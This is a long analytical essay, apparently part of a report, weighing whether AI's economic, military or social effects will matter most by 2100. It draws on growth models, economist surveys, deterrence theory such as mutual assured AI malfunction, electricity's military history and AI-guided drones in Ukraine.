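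A larger economy also doesn't necessarily make people richer. If a country's population doubles, its output may double too, but the average person is no better off. The gain for humans from a billion AI workers depends on whether those workers can give each person more or better things. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that this would make explosive growth significantly harder if AI couldn't speed up research. They give about even odds that widespread automation, followed by explosive growth, will happen by 2100. They warn against high confidence because the forecast applies growth models well beyond the conditions in which economists have tested them.

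Governments could also slow the process, for example by banning AI from certain kinds of work. Erdil and Besiroglu judge it unlikely that regulation would prevent explosive growth, and they cite England as a precedent. England banned the export of machines and the emigration of skilled workers to keep its industrial technology at home, but smugglers got both out from the 1780s onwards, and Parliament had given up by the 1840s. The case is a poor guide to what would happen if most large countries wanted to slow AI down together, because England was protecting a lead over its neighbours and didn't want to slow its own factories.

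### The tasks left to humans

The main economic objection is that tasks AI can't do will limit overall growth. The economist William Baumol showed that sectors with little productivity growth, such as health care and education, take up a growing share of spending as other things get cheaper. If AI made manufactured goods almost free but a nurse could still care for only five patients, nursing and similar work would come to make up most of the economy, and the economy would grow only as fast as that work did. Aghion and colleagues have shown that growth can stay limited even when machines do nearly every task.

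Erdil and Besiroglu reply that the work left over would have to be a large share of the total to hold back output. They imagine an economy in which all tasks are necessary, machines do some of them at almost no cost, and people move to the rest. If a tenth of tasks stay human, each of those tasks gets ten times as many workers, and the other nine-tenths no longer limit output. Under a middling assumption about how much a shortage in one task limits the others, output rises by a factor of 1 ÷ 0.1², or 100.

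The table shows the results of the same formula for other shares. It also gives each total gain as an average annual growth rate if the change takes ten years and if it takes forty years, about as long as electrification took.

| Share of tasks left to humans | Output multiplied by | Extra growth a year, over 10 years | Extra growth a year, over 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1.11 | 1.0% | 0.3% |
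| 50% | 4 | 14.9% | 3.5% |
| 25% | 16 | 32.0% | 7.2% |
| 10% | 100 | 58.5% | 12.2% |

The first row uses Acemoglu's assumption that AI affects about 5% of output. Even if AI did the work behind that 5% for free, the economy would be only about 11% larger. So sceptics and believers in explosive growth disagree mostly about how much work AI will be able to take over, and much less about how an economy would respond.

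The larger numbers in the table are too high. The formula assumes unlimited AI labour for every automated task, but Erdil and Besiroglu calculated that all the computing hardware in the world in 2023 could run at most 100 million human-equivalent workers, fewer than the American labour force. It also assumes that a redundant call-centre worker can become a nurse. The assumption about shortages comes from studies of how easily firms today swap machines for workers, and an economy in which machines did nine-tenths of the work might behave differently. Erdil and Besiroglu say they lack good information on what share of tasks humans would still do, and they consider this the least robust of their arguments for explosive growth.

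Kishtainy reports that the economist William Nordhaus tested the conditions for runaway growth against economic data and found that most were far from being met. Much of the economy is physical, and people still have to do work such as cutting hair and comforting toddlers.

### What economists forecast

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work at AI companies or on AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public. Participants spent an average of eight hours on the survey. They first forecast what they expected of the American economy in 2030 and 2050, then what they would expect if AI progress by 2030 were slow, moderate or rapid.

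The three scenarios describe what AI can do, and participants had to judge how widely people would use it. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks, and matches their current cost and reliability. It can outperform every freelance software engineer, and robots can help in any home or factory. Economists gave this scenario an average probability of 14.0%, against 47.4% for moderate progress and 38.6% for slow progress.

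| Economists' median forecast | Recent level | 2030, own expectations | 2030, rapid progress | 2050, own expectations | 2050, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual GDP growth | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Annual growth in total factor productivity | 1.0% | 1.2% | 2.0% | 1.5% | 2.5% |
| Adults working or looking for work | 62.6% | 61.0% | about 59% | 58.3% | 55.0% |

The growth figures are averages over the five years before each date. Every other group also expected growth of about 2.5% for 2030, somewhat above the roughly 2% in most official and private forecasts. The economists expect that by 2030 AI will speed up productivity growth about half as much as the computer boom of the late 1990s did, and by 2050 about as much. That would be a considerable effect, but far smaller than that of a new industrial revolution.

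The forecasts for rapid progress are more surprising. Even assuming AI that beats humans at most tasks, economists expected growth of only 3.5% a year, less than the rate of about 4% that America sustained from 1951 to 1973. Erdil and Besiroglu would expect growth nearer 30% if such AI took over most human labour. To explain their forecasts, the economists most often mentioned the decades that passed before electricity, cars and personal computers raised productivity. They also mentioned ageing populations, trade wars, and the time it takes to build power plants and data centres. Some of these are good reasons to expect a delay, but they are less convincing as reasons why growth would still be 3.5% twenty years after AI had overtaken people at most tasks.

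The medians also don't show how uncertain the economists were. For 2050, assuming rapid AI progress, the median economist gave an 80% chance that annual growth would be between 1.0% and 7.0%. The median AI expert's forecast of 5.3% falls within that range. Karger and colleagues found that experts' disagreement about the long run was mostly about how very capable AI would affect the economy, and much less about how soon it would arrive. A more capable AI model therefore won't settle the disagreement by itself.

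Work changes more than output does in these forecasts. If progress is rapid, economists expect 55% of adults to be working or looking for work in 2050, the lowest share since well before most women took paid jobs. If progress is slow, they expect 59.2%. The difference is around 10 million jobs, which Karger and colleagues count as lost to AI, though they caution that a world with rapid progress would differ from a slow one in other ways too. The economists' combined forecast puts the chance of participation below 45% at about one in seven. They also expect the richest tenth of households to own 80% of the country's wealth in 2050, up from 71.2% in 2023. According to Karger and colleagues, the share was last that high in 1939.

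The economists who doubt that AI will transform growth still think it could transform who works and who owns things. That possibility is a better reason to put economic effects first than their growth forecasts are.

The survey's obvious weakness is its low response rate. Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts, and only 147, or about 3%, completed it. Adjusting the economists' results for experience and region made little difference, but the researchers couldn't adjust for the traits that make someone willing to spend eight hours forecasting the effects of AI. Only two of the 69 economists were among the well-known figures, such as Nobel laureates, that the researchers had hoped to include.

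### Adoption, productivity and jobs so far

Many people have tried AI, but they use it for only a small part of their work. In *AI as Normal Technology*, slides for a World Bank conference, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan reports that 40% of American adults use generative AI but that it assists only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. LEAP's starting figure of about 4.1% is only slightly higher. In May 2026, AI Frontiers reported from Census Bureau data that in most sectors, fewer than 10% of businesses used AI. Use is heavier in a few sectors, such as technology and finance, and those may matter most for growth at this stage.

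Studies of individual firms find that AI raises their productivity, but any effect on the economy as a whole is much harder to see. American total factor productivity was growing by just under 1% a year in 2025, well below the 2% or so of the decades after the Second World War. Kishtainy notes that people already speak of an AI "productivity paradox", after the economist Robert Solow's remark that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. The case for explosive growth depends partly on research, which hasn't obviously sped up either. AI Frontiers points out that American patents per researcher haven't jumped and that drug approvals take as long as before, though it grants that AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, cut the time needed to solve some problems in biology from months to hours.

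The clearest sign that AI is affecting jobs is among young workers. In a study that Karger and colleagues review, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen (2025) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the American occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed work since generative AI came into wide use. Employment of older workers in the same occupations changed little. Pay in the exposed jobs rose, which is consistent with firms keeping experienced staff and no longer hiring beginners.

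Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found a similar decline among young workers in Denmark, but it was no steeper at firms that had adopted generative AI. This weakens the AI explanation, because if chatbots were replacing junior staff, the firms that use them should have cut the most. Something else could have reduced hiring in these occupations at the same time, such as a general fall in demand for their services. Employers that hadn't yet adopted AI may also have held back from hiring because they expected to adopt it, though the Danish result doesn't directly support this.

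Two broader American studies in the same review had mixed results. Martha Gimbel and colleagues found that the overall mix of occupations was roughly stable. Davis (2026) found that employment in the most exposed sectors had lagged the rest of the economy since late 2022, but wages there had not fallen.

These results fit Acemoglu's forecast well, but they are only weak evidence against explosive growth, because both sides would expect small early effects. Erdil and Besiroglu's argument applies only once AI can replace human labour across most of the economy, and nobody claims that it could do so in 2025.

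### Does slow diffusion lower the rank?

Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, also a computer scientist, argue that AI will spread slowly, a view they call AI as Normal Technology. By "normal" they mean that people should think about AI as they do about other powerful general-purpose technologies, such as electricity. They expect its effects to come slowly even if its abilities keep improving quickly.

The path from invention to effect can be divided into four stages. Researchers develop a capability, such as a language model that can write computer code. Companies turn it into a product, people learn to use the product, and then organisations and laws change to make full use of it. Each stage has its own limits on speed, and a better model mostly speeds up the first. The later stages can take decades. American air traffic control still runs on technology from the middle of the twentieth century,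 although the people involved know the drawbacks.

Narayanan and Kapoor think that people who call AI's adoption uniquely fast are confusing deployment with diffusion. A company can put a new model in front of hundreds of millions of people overnight, but that doesn't mean they'll use it for anything important. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, fewer than 1% of its users ran one on a given day. In surveys by the American Medical Association, the share of doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024. Both figures are old by the standards of AI, and the first was partly due to poor design, since use of the thinking models rose sharply once ChatGPT began to choose the model automatically.

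AI might also speed up its own adoption. AI Frontiers suggests that AI, unlike electricity, could do some of the paperwork for regulatory compliance. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that better technology can remove external limits such as licensing rules and liability law, even if AI learns to improve itself. But they concede that self-improving AI would make their whole thesis more likely to be wrong.

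The eventual effects could still be large. Narayanan and Kapoor say that their expectations for AI's impact on labour are toward the aggressive end of what economists predict. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply to them, points out that an effect can arrive gradually and still end up out of the ordinary. Steam, for example, raised productivity only after 1830, according to Kishtainy, because the industries that used it early were such a small part of the economy.

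If AI adds one percentage point to annual growth from 2030 onwards, the economy in 2100 will be about twice as large as it would otherwise have been. If the extra growth starts in 2050 instead, the economy will be about 64% larger. The twenty-year delay removes more than a third of the gain, but what remains is still large. A slow start would therefore do little to lower the rank a historian in 2100 would give economic effects, provided that the extra growth does come and continues.

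The ranking in 2035 depends on whether the other effects are as slow as the economic ones. Armed forces also have long delays, as Ding and Dafoe found with electricity. But a lonely person can start confiding in a chatbot without waiting for a company to reorganise or a legislature to act. Narayanan and Kapoor cite AI companions as a social effect that surprised most observers, and it appeared while productivity figures had barely moved. Social effects could quite plausibly matter most for the first decade or two and fall behind later.

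Some of the obstacles they describe would permanently shrink the economic effects. In legal services, they argue, AI's productivity gains can lead to an arms race. If both sides in a lawsuit use AI to write ten times as many pages, the lawyers are far more productive by one measure, but the dispute ends much as it would have without AI. Economic effects would deserve a lower rank if much of the economy worked like this.

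The speed of AI adoption also matters more for jobs than for output. If AI takes over a clerk's occupation over thirty years, most of the clerks will retire before it finishes, and fewer young people will train to replace them. If it takes three years, employers will dismiss people in the middle of their careers. The economy may end up producing the same amount either way, but a slow transition does much less damage. So if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that AI will spread slowly, people who rank economic effects first because they expect mass unemployment have a good reason to rank them lower. People who rank them first because of how wealthy the world could be in 2100 have much less reason to do so.

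## The case for military effects first

A war could stop countries from enjoying the wealth they create, a possibility that forecasts of a much richer world in 2100 leave out. There are three separate arguments for ranking AI's military effects above its economic ones. The first is that wars have often decided who makes the rules that everyone else lives and trades under, so a brief military lead could outweigh decades of growth. The second is that advanced AI will give a single state a lead that no rival can resist. The third, which doesn't depend on the other two, is that a war between great powers could kill a huge number of people very quickly. If AI made such a war even slightly more likely, the expected harm might exceed AI's other effects.

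### Who makes the rules

A war can have lasting political effects that don't show up in growth figures. The economies of Germany and Japan returned to their pre-war paths, as Dafoe notes, but their systems of government did not. American officials drafted the constitution that Japan has used since 1947.

The sociologist Charles Tilly argued in *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime* (1985) that war produced the national state. European rulers needed money to hold off or defeat their competitors. They could raise it for a while by conquering, selling what they owned or robbing the rich, but in the long run they needed regular taxes and willing lenders. So they built tax systems and began to protect the merchants and bankers who could finance them. They also disarmed their own nobles. The Tudors, for example, broke up the private armies of the great English lords and pulled down their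 fortresses. Together, taxing, borrowing and disarming created national states, though none of these rulers had set out to do so.

Tilly borrows an example from the historian Frederic Lane to show how force affects ordinary business. In the example, a prince needs 50 million pounds to keep out foreign enemies and control his subjects, but he collects 75 million in tax for the purpose and keeps the other 25 million. One of his merchants pays 10 pounds of that tax and gets safe access to world markets, while foreign competitors pay their own princes 15. The merchant has a 5-pound advantage because his prince supplies protection more cheaply, and an accountant would record it as trading profit even though it comes from an army.

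The historian William McNeill covered a much longer period in *The Pursuit of Power* (1982). According to *Precis* (2016), an MIT OpenCourseWare course summary of the book, he held that a technology which changes the cost or scarcity of weapons also changes how concentrated power is. The New York Review of Books retells several of his cases. Bronze weapons were scarce, which kept ordinary farmers out of serious fighting. From about 1200 BC, iron weapons were cheap enough for farmers to own, and aristocrats lost some of their power. Peoples who had learned to fight from horseback restored aristocratic rule from about 600 BC. Much later, European townsmen used the crossbow, which didn't require a knight's constant practice, against their feudal enemies.

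If AI follows this pattern, its effect on who holds power will depend on what the weapons cost. A guidance chip that any militia can buy would spread power, while a system that needs a hundred-billion-dollar data centre would concentrate it.

This history supports the claim that war can reshape societies, but it doesn't clearly show that war matters more than economics. Tilly admits that his essay offers "few illustrations and no evidence worthy of the name", and says that capitalism and state-building reinforced each other. McNeill attributes the speed of European development to military competition and markets together. He also thought that the earliest rulers probably owed their power more to religion than to arms, which counts against the view that force came first everywhere.

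Conquest doesn't always let the victors impose their own way of life, either. In McNeill's account, the early horse-breeding invaders of China, India and the Middle East gradually allied with the farmers they had conquered and gave up many of their old customs. The New York Review of Books' critic admired the book greatly but thought it relied too heavily on population growth as an explanation and almost ignored fortification. The neglect of forts is a serious omission here because good walls limit what better weapons can achieve.

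A short military lead is therefore most likely to outweigh decades of growth if the winner can make the result permanent, which most past winners couldn't do. People who expect AI to change this usually have a particular kind of AI in mind.

### A decisive lead

Superintelligence means AI that is vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in "The Free World Must Prevail", part of *Situational Awareness*, that whoever leads on superintelligence will have complete military dominance over everyone else.

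He argues that a state with superintelligence could do research with the equivalent of billions of scientists and engineers working day and night. They could get through a century of military invention in less than ten years, so a lead of one to three years in AI would mean a lead of decades in weapons. Robot factories would then build the new weapons in enormous numbers.

Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to show how much a lead of decades in military technology matters. He puts the American-led coalition 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but the ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

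The comparison is good evidence that better technology can beat an army of similar size, but weaker evidence that it brings dominance. The coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait but did not try to take Baghdad, and Saddam Hussein governed Iraq for another twelve years. Iraq also had no nuclear weapons, and a government that could destroy a dozen of its enemy's cities would not have to accept defeat after a 100-hour ground war.

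Aschenbrenner answers that superintelligence would defeat nuclear weapons too. Better sensors could find submarines and mobile missile launchers, millions of tiny drones could sabotage them, and factories could build thousands of interceptors for every missile. His whole argument depends on this claim, because nuclear deterrence is the main reason a great power that falls behind in conventional weapons can still refuse the leading power's demands. He gives no test results for any of these capabilities, and he concedes that unknown scientific limits and practical difficulties could slow progress.

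Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) work through the submarine case more carefully in *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI. They suppose that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing progress ten times as fast. By 2040 the field would have made a century's worth of progress, and the United States would not yet have deployed the last of its twelve planned Columbia-class submarines. The navy would be sending out a vessel designed to hide from sensors many decades out of date.

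This example is an illustration, not a forecast. Even after a scientific advance, someone would have to build and maintain a network of sensors across an ocean, and the same AI could presumably help designers make submarines quieter. But the example shows how AI could upset the nuclear balance without a robot army, and it requires much less than Aschenbrenner's billions of scientists.

Pruet and colleagues also report that AI had not changed the foundations of national power by February 2026. Either the models weren't capable enough, they write, or nobody had found the right way to use them. OpenAI has a commercial interest in governments taking AI seriously, so this admission is more credible than the opposite claim would be. Richard Danzig, a former navy secretary they interviewed, compared an army that can't absorb the technology to someone at a feast with his jaw wired shut. He thinks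 absorbing it is the main problem for armed forces.

The decisive-lead argument also depends partly on the economic one. Aschenbrenner expects robot labour to raise economic growth to tens of percent a year, and he counts on the resulting factories to overwhelm the enemy. If Erdil and Besiroglu are wrong about explosive growth, this part of his case fails too.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

If one state could win permanent dominance this way, its rivals would have strong reasons to stop it first. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. In this standoff, no power tries to build superintelligence because each knows that the attempt would provoke sabotage.

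The name MAIM imitates mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side can destroy the other even after being hit first. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) explain that nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of revenge for an attack, while MAIM relies on the threat of wrecking a project before it succeeds. They compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran from getting a nuclear bomb.

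The threat would rise in steps. Spies would watch a rival's AI companies, then saboteurs would secretly interfere with their work. Open cyberattacks could follow and, as a last resort, missile or bomb strikes on data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja think all of this is practical today because the largest data centres are too big and give off too much heat to hide easily underground, security at most AI companies is lax, and the best chips come from a few fragile supply chains. The clearest trigger they give for an attack is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design the next generation of AI with no human involvement.

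Several critics doubt that one state could get far enough ahead for any of this to be necessary. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney say the United States and China are probably only months apart in AI. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion could turn a few months into an unbeatable lead. They say most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years, which would give rivals time to react. David Abecassis thinks it could take days or weeks, in which case the warning would come too late.

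A different objection, from Iskander Rehman and colleagues, is that a state has little reason to obey the threat, because by stopping its AI project it would lose roughly what it would lose to sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that even a state determined to go on would have to spend heavily on protecting its data centres, and might choose slower and less alarming methods. That is a reasonable answer, but it describes how the threat could slow a race rather than prevent one.

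Protecting AI projects also creates risks. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that AI companies might become so good at keeping out spies and hackers that missiles would be the only credible threat left. A government that wanted to stop a rival would then have no quieter options to try first and would have to start with an act of war. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds that the standoff is stable only if each side can see and sabotage the other's projects.

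The same paper cites the Allied sabotage of Germany's nuclear programme in the Second World War and cyberattacks on the nuclear programmes of Iran and North Korea. These cases show that states do sabotage dangerous projects, but none was an attack on a nuclear power comparable in strength to the attacker, and North Korea got its bomb anyway. An American strike on Chinese data centres, or a Chinese strike on American ones, would have no real precedent.

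### Rare wars with enormous losses

The expected-value argument for putting military effects first holds even if no one wins. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI raises the chance of a war that kills 200 million people by one percentage point over this century. That adds 200 million × 0.01, or 2 million, expected deaths. Few other effects of AI would be on that scale, even though the war would most likely never happen.

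Pruet and colleagues' interviewees suggested some ways AI could make war more likely. If software speeds up decisions on both sides, officials have less time to find out that an alarm is false. If machines do the fighting, a government risks fewer of its own soldiers, so it loses less support at home by going to war. In the submarine example, a country that fears losing its hidden missiles has a reason to use them early.

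AI might also make war less likely. Better intelligence could show a government that its enemy is not about to attack, and Pruet and colleagues mention that AI could improve diplomacy. If AI lowered the chance of the imaginary war by one percentage point, it would save 2 million lives in expectation, a benefit as large as the harm from raising the chance by the same amount. So the argument gives a reason to think that military effects could be very large, but not a reason to expect harm rather than benefit.

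The calculation depends almost entirely on the largest wars. AI that made a border conflict 10% deadlier would be a disaster for the people there but would barely affect a ranking of AI's effects on the world. Survey estimates help only a little with the largest wars, which are rare, because the Delphi panel's definition of a catastrophe included purely financial losses and LEAP's forecast of mass deaths didn't separate war from other causes.

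### Electricity and the slow transformation of armies

Ding and Dafoe make the main reply to people who expect AI to transform war soon. They argue that a general-purpose technology changes armed forces much as it changes an economy. The changes come late, in many places at once, and partly through industry. Their test case is electricity from the mid-nineteenth century to the end of the First World War.

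Electricity gave armies and navies searchlights, telephones, wireless sets and electric firing mechanisms, but not the war-winning weapon that journalists and inventors had expected in the 1880s and 1890s, such as a ray of destruction or an engine that would shock enemy soldiers. On the dreadnought battleships that Britain introduced in 1906, electrical range finders and communications let one control position direct all the heavy guns, so the ship could hit targets much farther away. Ding and Dafoe think that people who worry mainly about killer robots are making the same mistake as those journalists and inventors. They expect AI to matter more in communications, intelligence, logistics and decision-making than in weapons.

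Electricity also strengthened armies by making factories more productive. Once each machine had its own motor, manufacturers could lay out a plant for mass production. American industry built more than 250,000 aircraft during the Second World War, more than Britain and Germany combined. Allied planners saw this connection and made electric power one of their main targets in Germany. Ding and Dafoe also cite Michael Beckley's study of hundreds of battles and wars between 1898 and 1987, which found that countries with more productive economies tended to fight more effectively.

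The delay was partly due to resistance from officers and difficulty keeping skilled staff. The US Navy could have used radio from 1899 but took about fifteen years to adopt it fully, because senior officers thought it would undermine their authority aboard ship. The US Army struggled to keep its electrician-sergeants because it paid them about $40 a month, while civilians with similar skills earned about $100. Even the quickest armed forces did not widely adopt important electrical inventions until just before the First World War, and radar arrived in the 1940s.

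Ding and Dafoe then ask which armies gained most. Russia pioneered some uses of electricity. It jammed Japanese radio in 1904, and its electric mines were good enough that Japan sent a delegation to study them. But it had few electrical engineers and no leading electrical companies, and it imported critical parts. At Tannenberg in 1914, one of its two armies had 25 telephones and a handful of Morse machines. The Germans had access to Russian messages and marching orders, and took 100,000 prisoners.

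Russia was poor as well as short of electricians, so general backwardness might explain the defeat. To check, Ding and Dafoe look at submarines, a new technology of the same period with few uses outside the navy. Russia did far better with these. Its Bars-class boats sank eight merchant ships in the Baltic in 1916 and 1917, against 15 for all the British submarines in that sea, and it launched the world's first submarine minelayer. A country could build good submarines with a small group of experts, but it needed a whole industry to electrify its army. The comparison is clever, but it involves only two countries and one general-purpose technology, and Ding and Dafoe acknowledge the limits of a single case.

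They date the current wave of AI to the early 2010s and suggest that, if AI follows the same timetable as electricity, its large military effects might not arrive until around the 2050s. That estimate depends on the start and end points chosen. In a footnote, they place the end of electricity's military transformation in the Second World War, about 75 years after the dynamo of 1866. Adding 75 years to the early 2010s gives the late 2080s. Both dates fall before 2100, so the delay weakens the case for ranking military effects first in 2035 much more than the case for ranking them first over the whole century.

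A technology can matter well before its economic effects arrive. In 1917, British codebreakers read the Zimmermann telegram, which proposed an alliance between Germany and Mexico and helped bring the United States into the First World War. American factories didn't switch to electric power on a large scale until the 1920s, so electrical communications affected the outcome of a world war before electricity had much effect on American productivity. Military effects can come first because an army needs to be only a little better than its enemy at the right moment, while thousands of workplaces have to change before economic statistics show a difference.

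The productivity part of the theory weakens the case for putting military effects first. If AI strengthens armies largely by improving factories, some of its military importance depends on earlier economic change.

### The atomic bomb as a counterexample

German chemists split the uranium atom in December 1938, and less than seven years later, in August 1945, the United States dropped two atomic bombs. A few thousand scientists with a very large budget had produced a weapon that changed what every great power could threaten, and generals didn't have to reorganise every regiment, or factory owners replace their machines, for it to do so.

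This doesn't contradict Ding and Dafoe, who classify nuclear fission as a narrow technology with only a few military uses. Submarines also spread quickly. The US Navy introduced the first modern one in 1900, and by 1913 all the leading navies had substantial submarine fleets. The disagreement is about whether AI will behave like electricity or could produce something like the bomb, and it could do both. Most soldiers might take decades to use AI well, and in the meantime a government laboratory might use it to invent one device, such as a reliable submarine detector, that upset the nuclear balance in a few years. Arguments that armies will adopt AI slowly don't rule this out, but they are a reason to doubt that Aschenbrenner's robot armies will arrive on his schedule, because those would need a great deal of new industry.

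The bomb is a much worse precedent for permanent dominance. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one in 1949. In that time it did not force the Soviet army out of eastern Europe or stop the Soviet nuclear programme. It had few bombs at first and a war-weary population. Hendrycks and Khoja would say that a state with superintelligence would never lose its lead, because it could keep inventing weapons faster than its rivals. They may be right, but the state would also have to be willing to use that lead, and the United States was mostly unwilling to use the only true monopoly any country has had on a revolutionary weapon.

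### What AI has done in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine provides the most detailed evidence of AI in combat, and most of that evidence concerns small improvements to cheap drones. The best figures come from a report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, as cited in The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots*. CSIS found AI in reconnaissance, target recognition and navigation, but no system in its report handled every step from finding a target to hitting it.

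The largest gain is in navigation. A pilot normally steers an attack drone by its camera feed, and Russian jamming often cuts the link in the last part of the flight. With AI guidance, the drone can finish the approach by itself. According to CSIS, this raises the share of drones that hit from 10–20% to 70–80%, so one or two are often enough for a target that used to need eight or nine. One Ukrainian company sells a guidance module for $50 to $100.

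Software that recognises tanks, vehicles and soldiers now works at an average range of one kilometre in combat, up from 300 metres. AI also helps people behind the front. A network of listening stations costing about $500 each identifies drones by their sound up to 4.8 kilometres away and reports them within 12 seconds. A program called Griselda processes intercepted Russian messages, and its founder claims it does 99% of the transcription that people used to do. These are the sort of unglamorous uses in intelligence and communications that Ding and Dafoe predicted, though they have arrived well before the 2050s.

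Human pilots still guided most drone strikes in the period CSIS covers. Ukraine bought 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, equal to 0.5% of the roughly 2 million drones of all kinds it produced that year. If all of these were attack drones, and the AI-enhanced ones hit 75% of the time and the rest 15%, the AI-enhanced drones would have made only about 2.5% of the hits. The true share could be lower, since some AI-enhanced drones may not have had the best guidance.

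Claims about ground robots need the same caution, because a robot can keep a soldier out of danger without using any AI. In 2026 President Zelensky announced that Ukraine had captured a Russian position using only drones and ground robots. Robots of this kind completed more than 22,000 missions in the first three months of the year. But in a similar attack near Lyptsi in December 2024, people controlled the ground robots remotely throughout.

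Ukraine has since begun to use more autonomous weapons. In Teslova (2026), *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*, Nick Brown of the defence intelligence company Janes describes the Hornet, a drone whose software was trained on thousands of hours of footage of Russian equipment. Ukraine can launch hundreds of Hornets towards an area more than 100 miles away, where AI directs them onto military targets as they find them. The Hornet does much more than steer the last stretch towards a target a pilot has chosen. It makes CSIS's finding that fully autonomous weapons were absent from the battlefield look dated, although Brown does not say whether a person approves each strike.

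Official totals are less useful for judging AI because they include ordinary drones with human pilots. Gamereactor's *Ukraine says drones now destroy over 80% of enemy targets* reports that Ukraine's defence ministry recorded more than 819,000 drone strikes on video in 2025. *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (Thomas, 2026) attributes its figure to the former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov. The 80% figure is a share of confirmed targets destroyed, while the 95% figure is a share of strikes.

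The totals may also overstate what drones contribute. Ukrainian units earn points for verified strikes and can exchange the points for equipment, which encourages them to film everything and claim as much as they can. Because artillery shells don't carry cameras as drones do, a count of confirmed hits will tend to miss some of what artillery does. CSIS's figures come from dozens of interviews with soldiers and drone manufacturers. The manufacturers have products to sell, and soldiers may remember successes better than failures. A several-fold improvement in accuracy is believable when jamming is the main cause of misses, but the exact percentages need independent confirmation.

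### From hit rates to the balance of power

A higher hit rate is a tactical gain. AI would shift the balance of power only if it let one side take, hold or demand something that side couldn't have got by spending the same money on ordinary weapons. The closest thing to evidence of this is the pressure on Russian supplies. George Barros of the Institute for the Study of War, quoted by Teslova, argues that Ukraine's drones are pushing Russian logistics farther from the front and that the war is "not a stalemate". An army whose fuel and ammunition have to travel farther by road will find it harder to attack.

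That does not show that AI has changed who is winning. Analysts cited by Gamereactor stress that drones work alongside infantry, artillery and armour, and that holding ground still takes more than drones. Russia has adapted as well, and neither side has kept a useful idea to itself. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) describes how Russia escalated its air attacks in 2026 with conventional and jet-powered drones, while Ukraine developed interceptor drones.

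If both armies adopt AI guidance, the balance between them could stay the same while the fighting gets much worse. Cutting the number of drones needed per target from eight or nine to one or two would let the same stock destroy roughly five or six times as many targets. Soldiers on both sides would have to spread out, move at night or stay underground. Such a change in how armies fight would be a large military effect even if neither side became stronger relative to the other. It would matter less to a general history of the century than the end of nuclear deterrence would.

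Cheap guidance could especially help weaker states. The political scientist Michael Horowitz has suggested that commercial AI may spread quickly and narrow the gap between armed forces. Ukraine partly fits this view, since it is holding off a much larger enemy with $50 guidance modules. Ding and Dafoe would point out that it also has the engineers and workshops to build 2 million drones in a year. A country without those engineers and workshops could buy the same modules and still be unable to use AI across the rest of its army, much as Russia made good electric mines but failed to electrify its forces as a whole. Nobody knows how the war would have gone without AI, and Ukraine was already fighting with large numbers of human-piloted drones before it bought AI-enhanced ones in quantity.

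Combat in Ukraine is close to irrelevant to the argument about a decisive lead. A drone's ability to follow a truck at 80 kilometres an hour is very little evidence about whether a future AI could find every submarine in the Pacific. Sceptics therefore can't use the slow-moving front line to refute Aschenbrenner, and he can't use drone hit rates as support.

The war in Ukraine may have changed how governments think about AI. Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025) write in *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* that observers now widely see AI on the Ukrainian battlefield, along with export controls on chips and huge investments in computing, as signs that AI is becoming central to competition between states. If governments believe this strongly enough, AI could cause a war before it has transformed any army. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country like Russia, with a weak AI industry, might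 choose preventive war if it lost hope of stealing or sabotaging its rivals' best systems. If a state bombed a rival's data centres in 2030 because it feared the weapon they would produce by 2035, AI would have had a major military effect even if that weapon turned out to be impossible.

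## The case for effects on psychology and social relations first

People who rank AI's social effects first think most large events start with beliefs. A government might bomb a rival's data centres, for example, because it fears a future weapon. Soldiers fight for countries and causes they believe in, and customers buy what they have learned to want. People get most of these beliefs and wants through language, from parents, preachers, teachers, newspapers and friends. AI now uses language too, so it could influence beliefs and wants directly. A steam engine could change what a family earned, but a chatbot could persuade a member of that family not to marry.

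On this view, AI will change what people want and whom they trust, and those changes will reshape economies and wars. Suppose chatbots made people content with less human company, and the average number of children per woman in some country fell from 1.6 to 1.3. The next generation would be about a fifth smaller than otherwise, so the country would have fewer workers and recruits, however AI changed its factories and drones. Nobody has shown that chatbots lower birth rates, but a change of this kind in private life could become historically important by 2100.

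The argument that social effects matter most because changed beliefs can lead to wars has the same weakness as the argument that economic effects matter most because wealth pays for armies. The classification rule counts a smaller workforce as an economic effect and an invasion as a military one, even if chatbots helped stir up the hatred behind the invasion. Social effects can therefore rank first only if the changes in people's minds and relationships are very large in themselves.

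### The comparison with print

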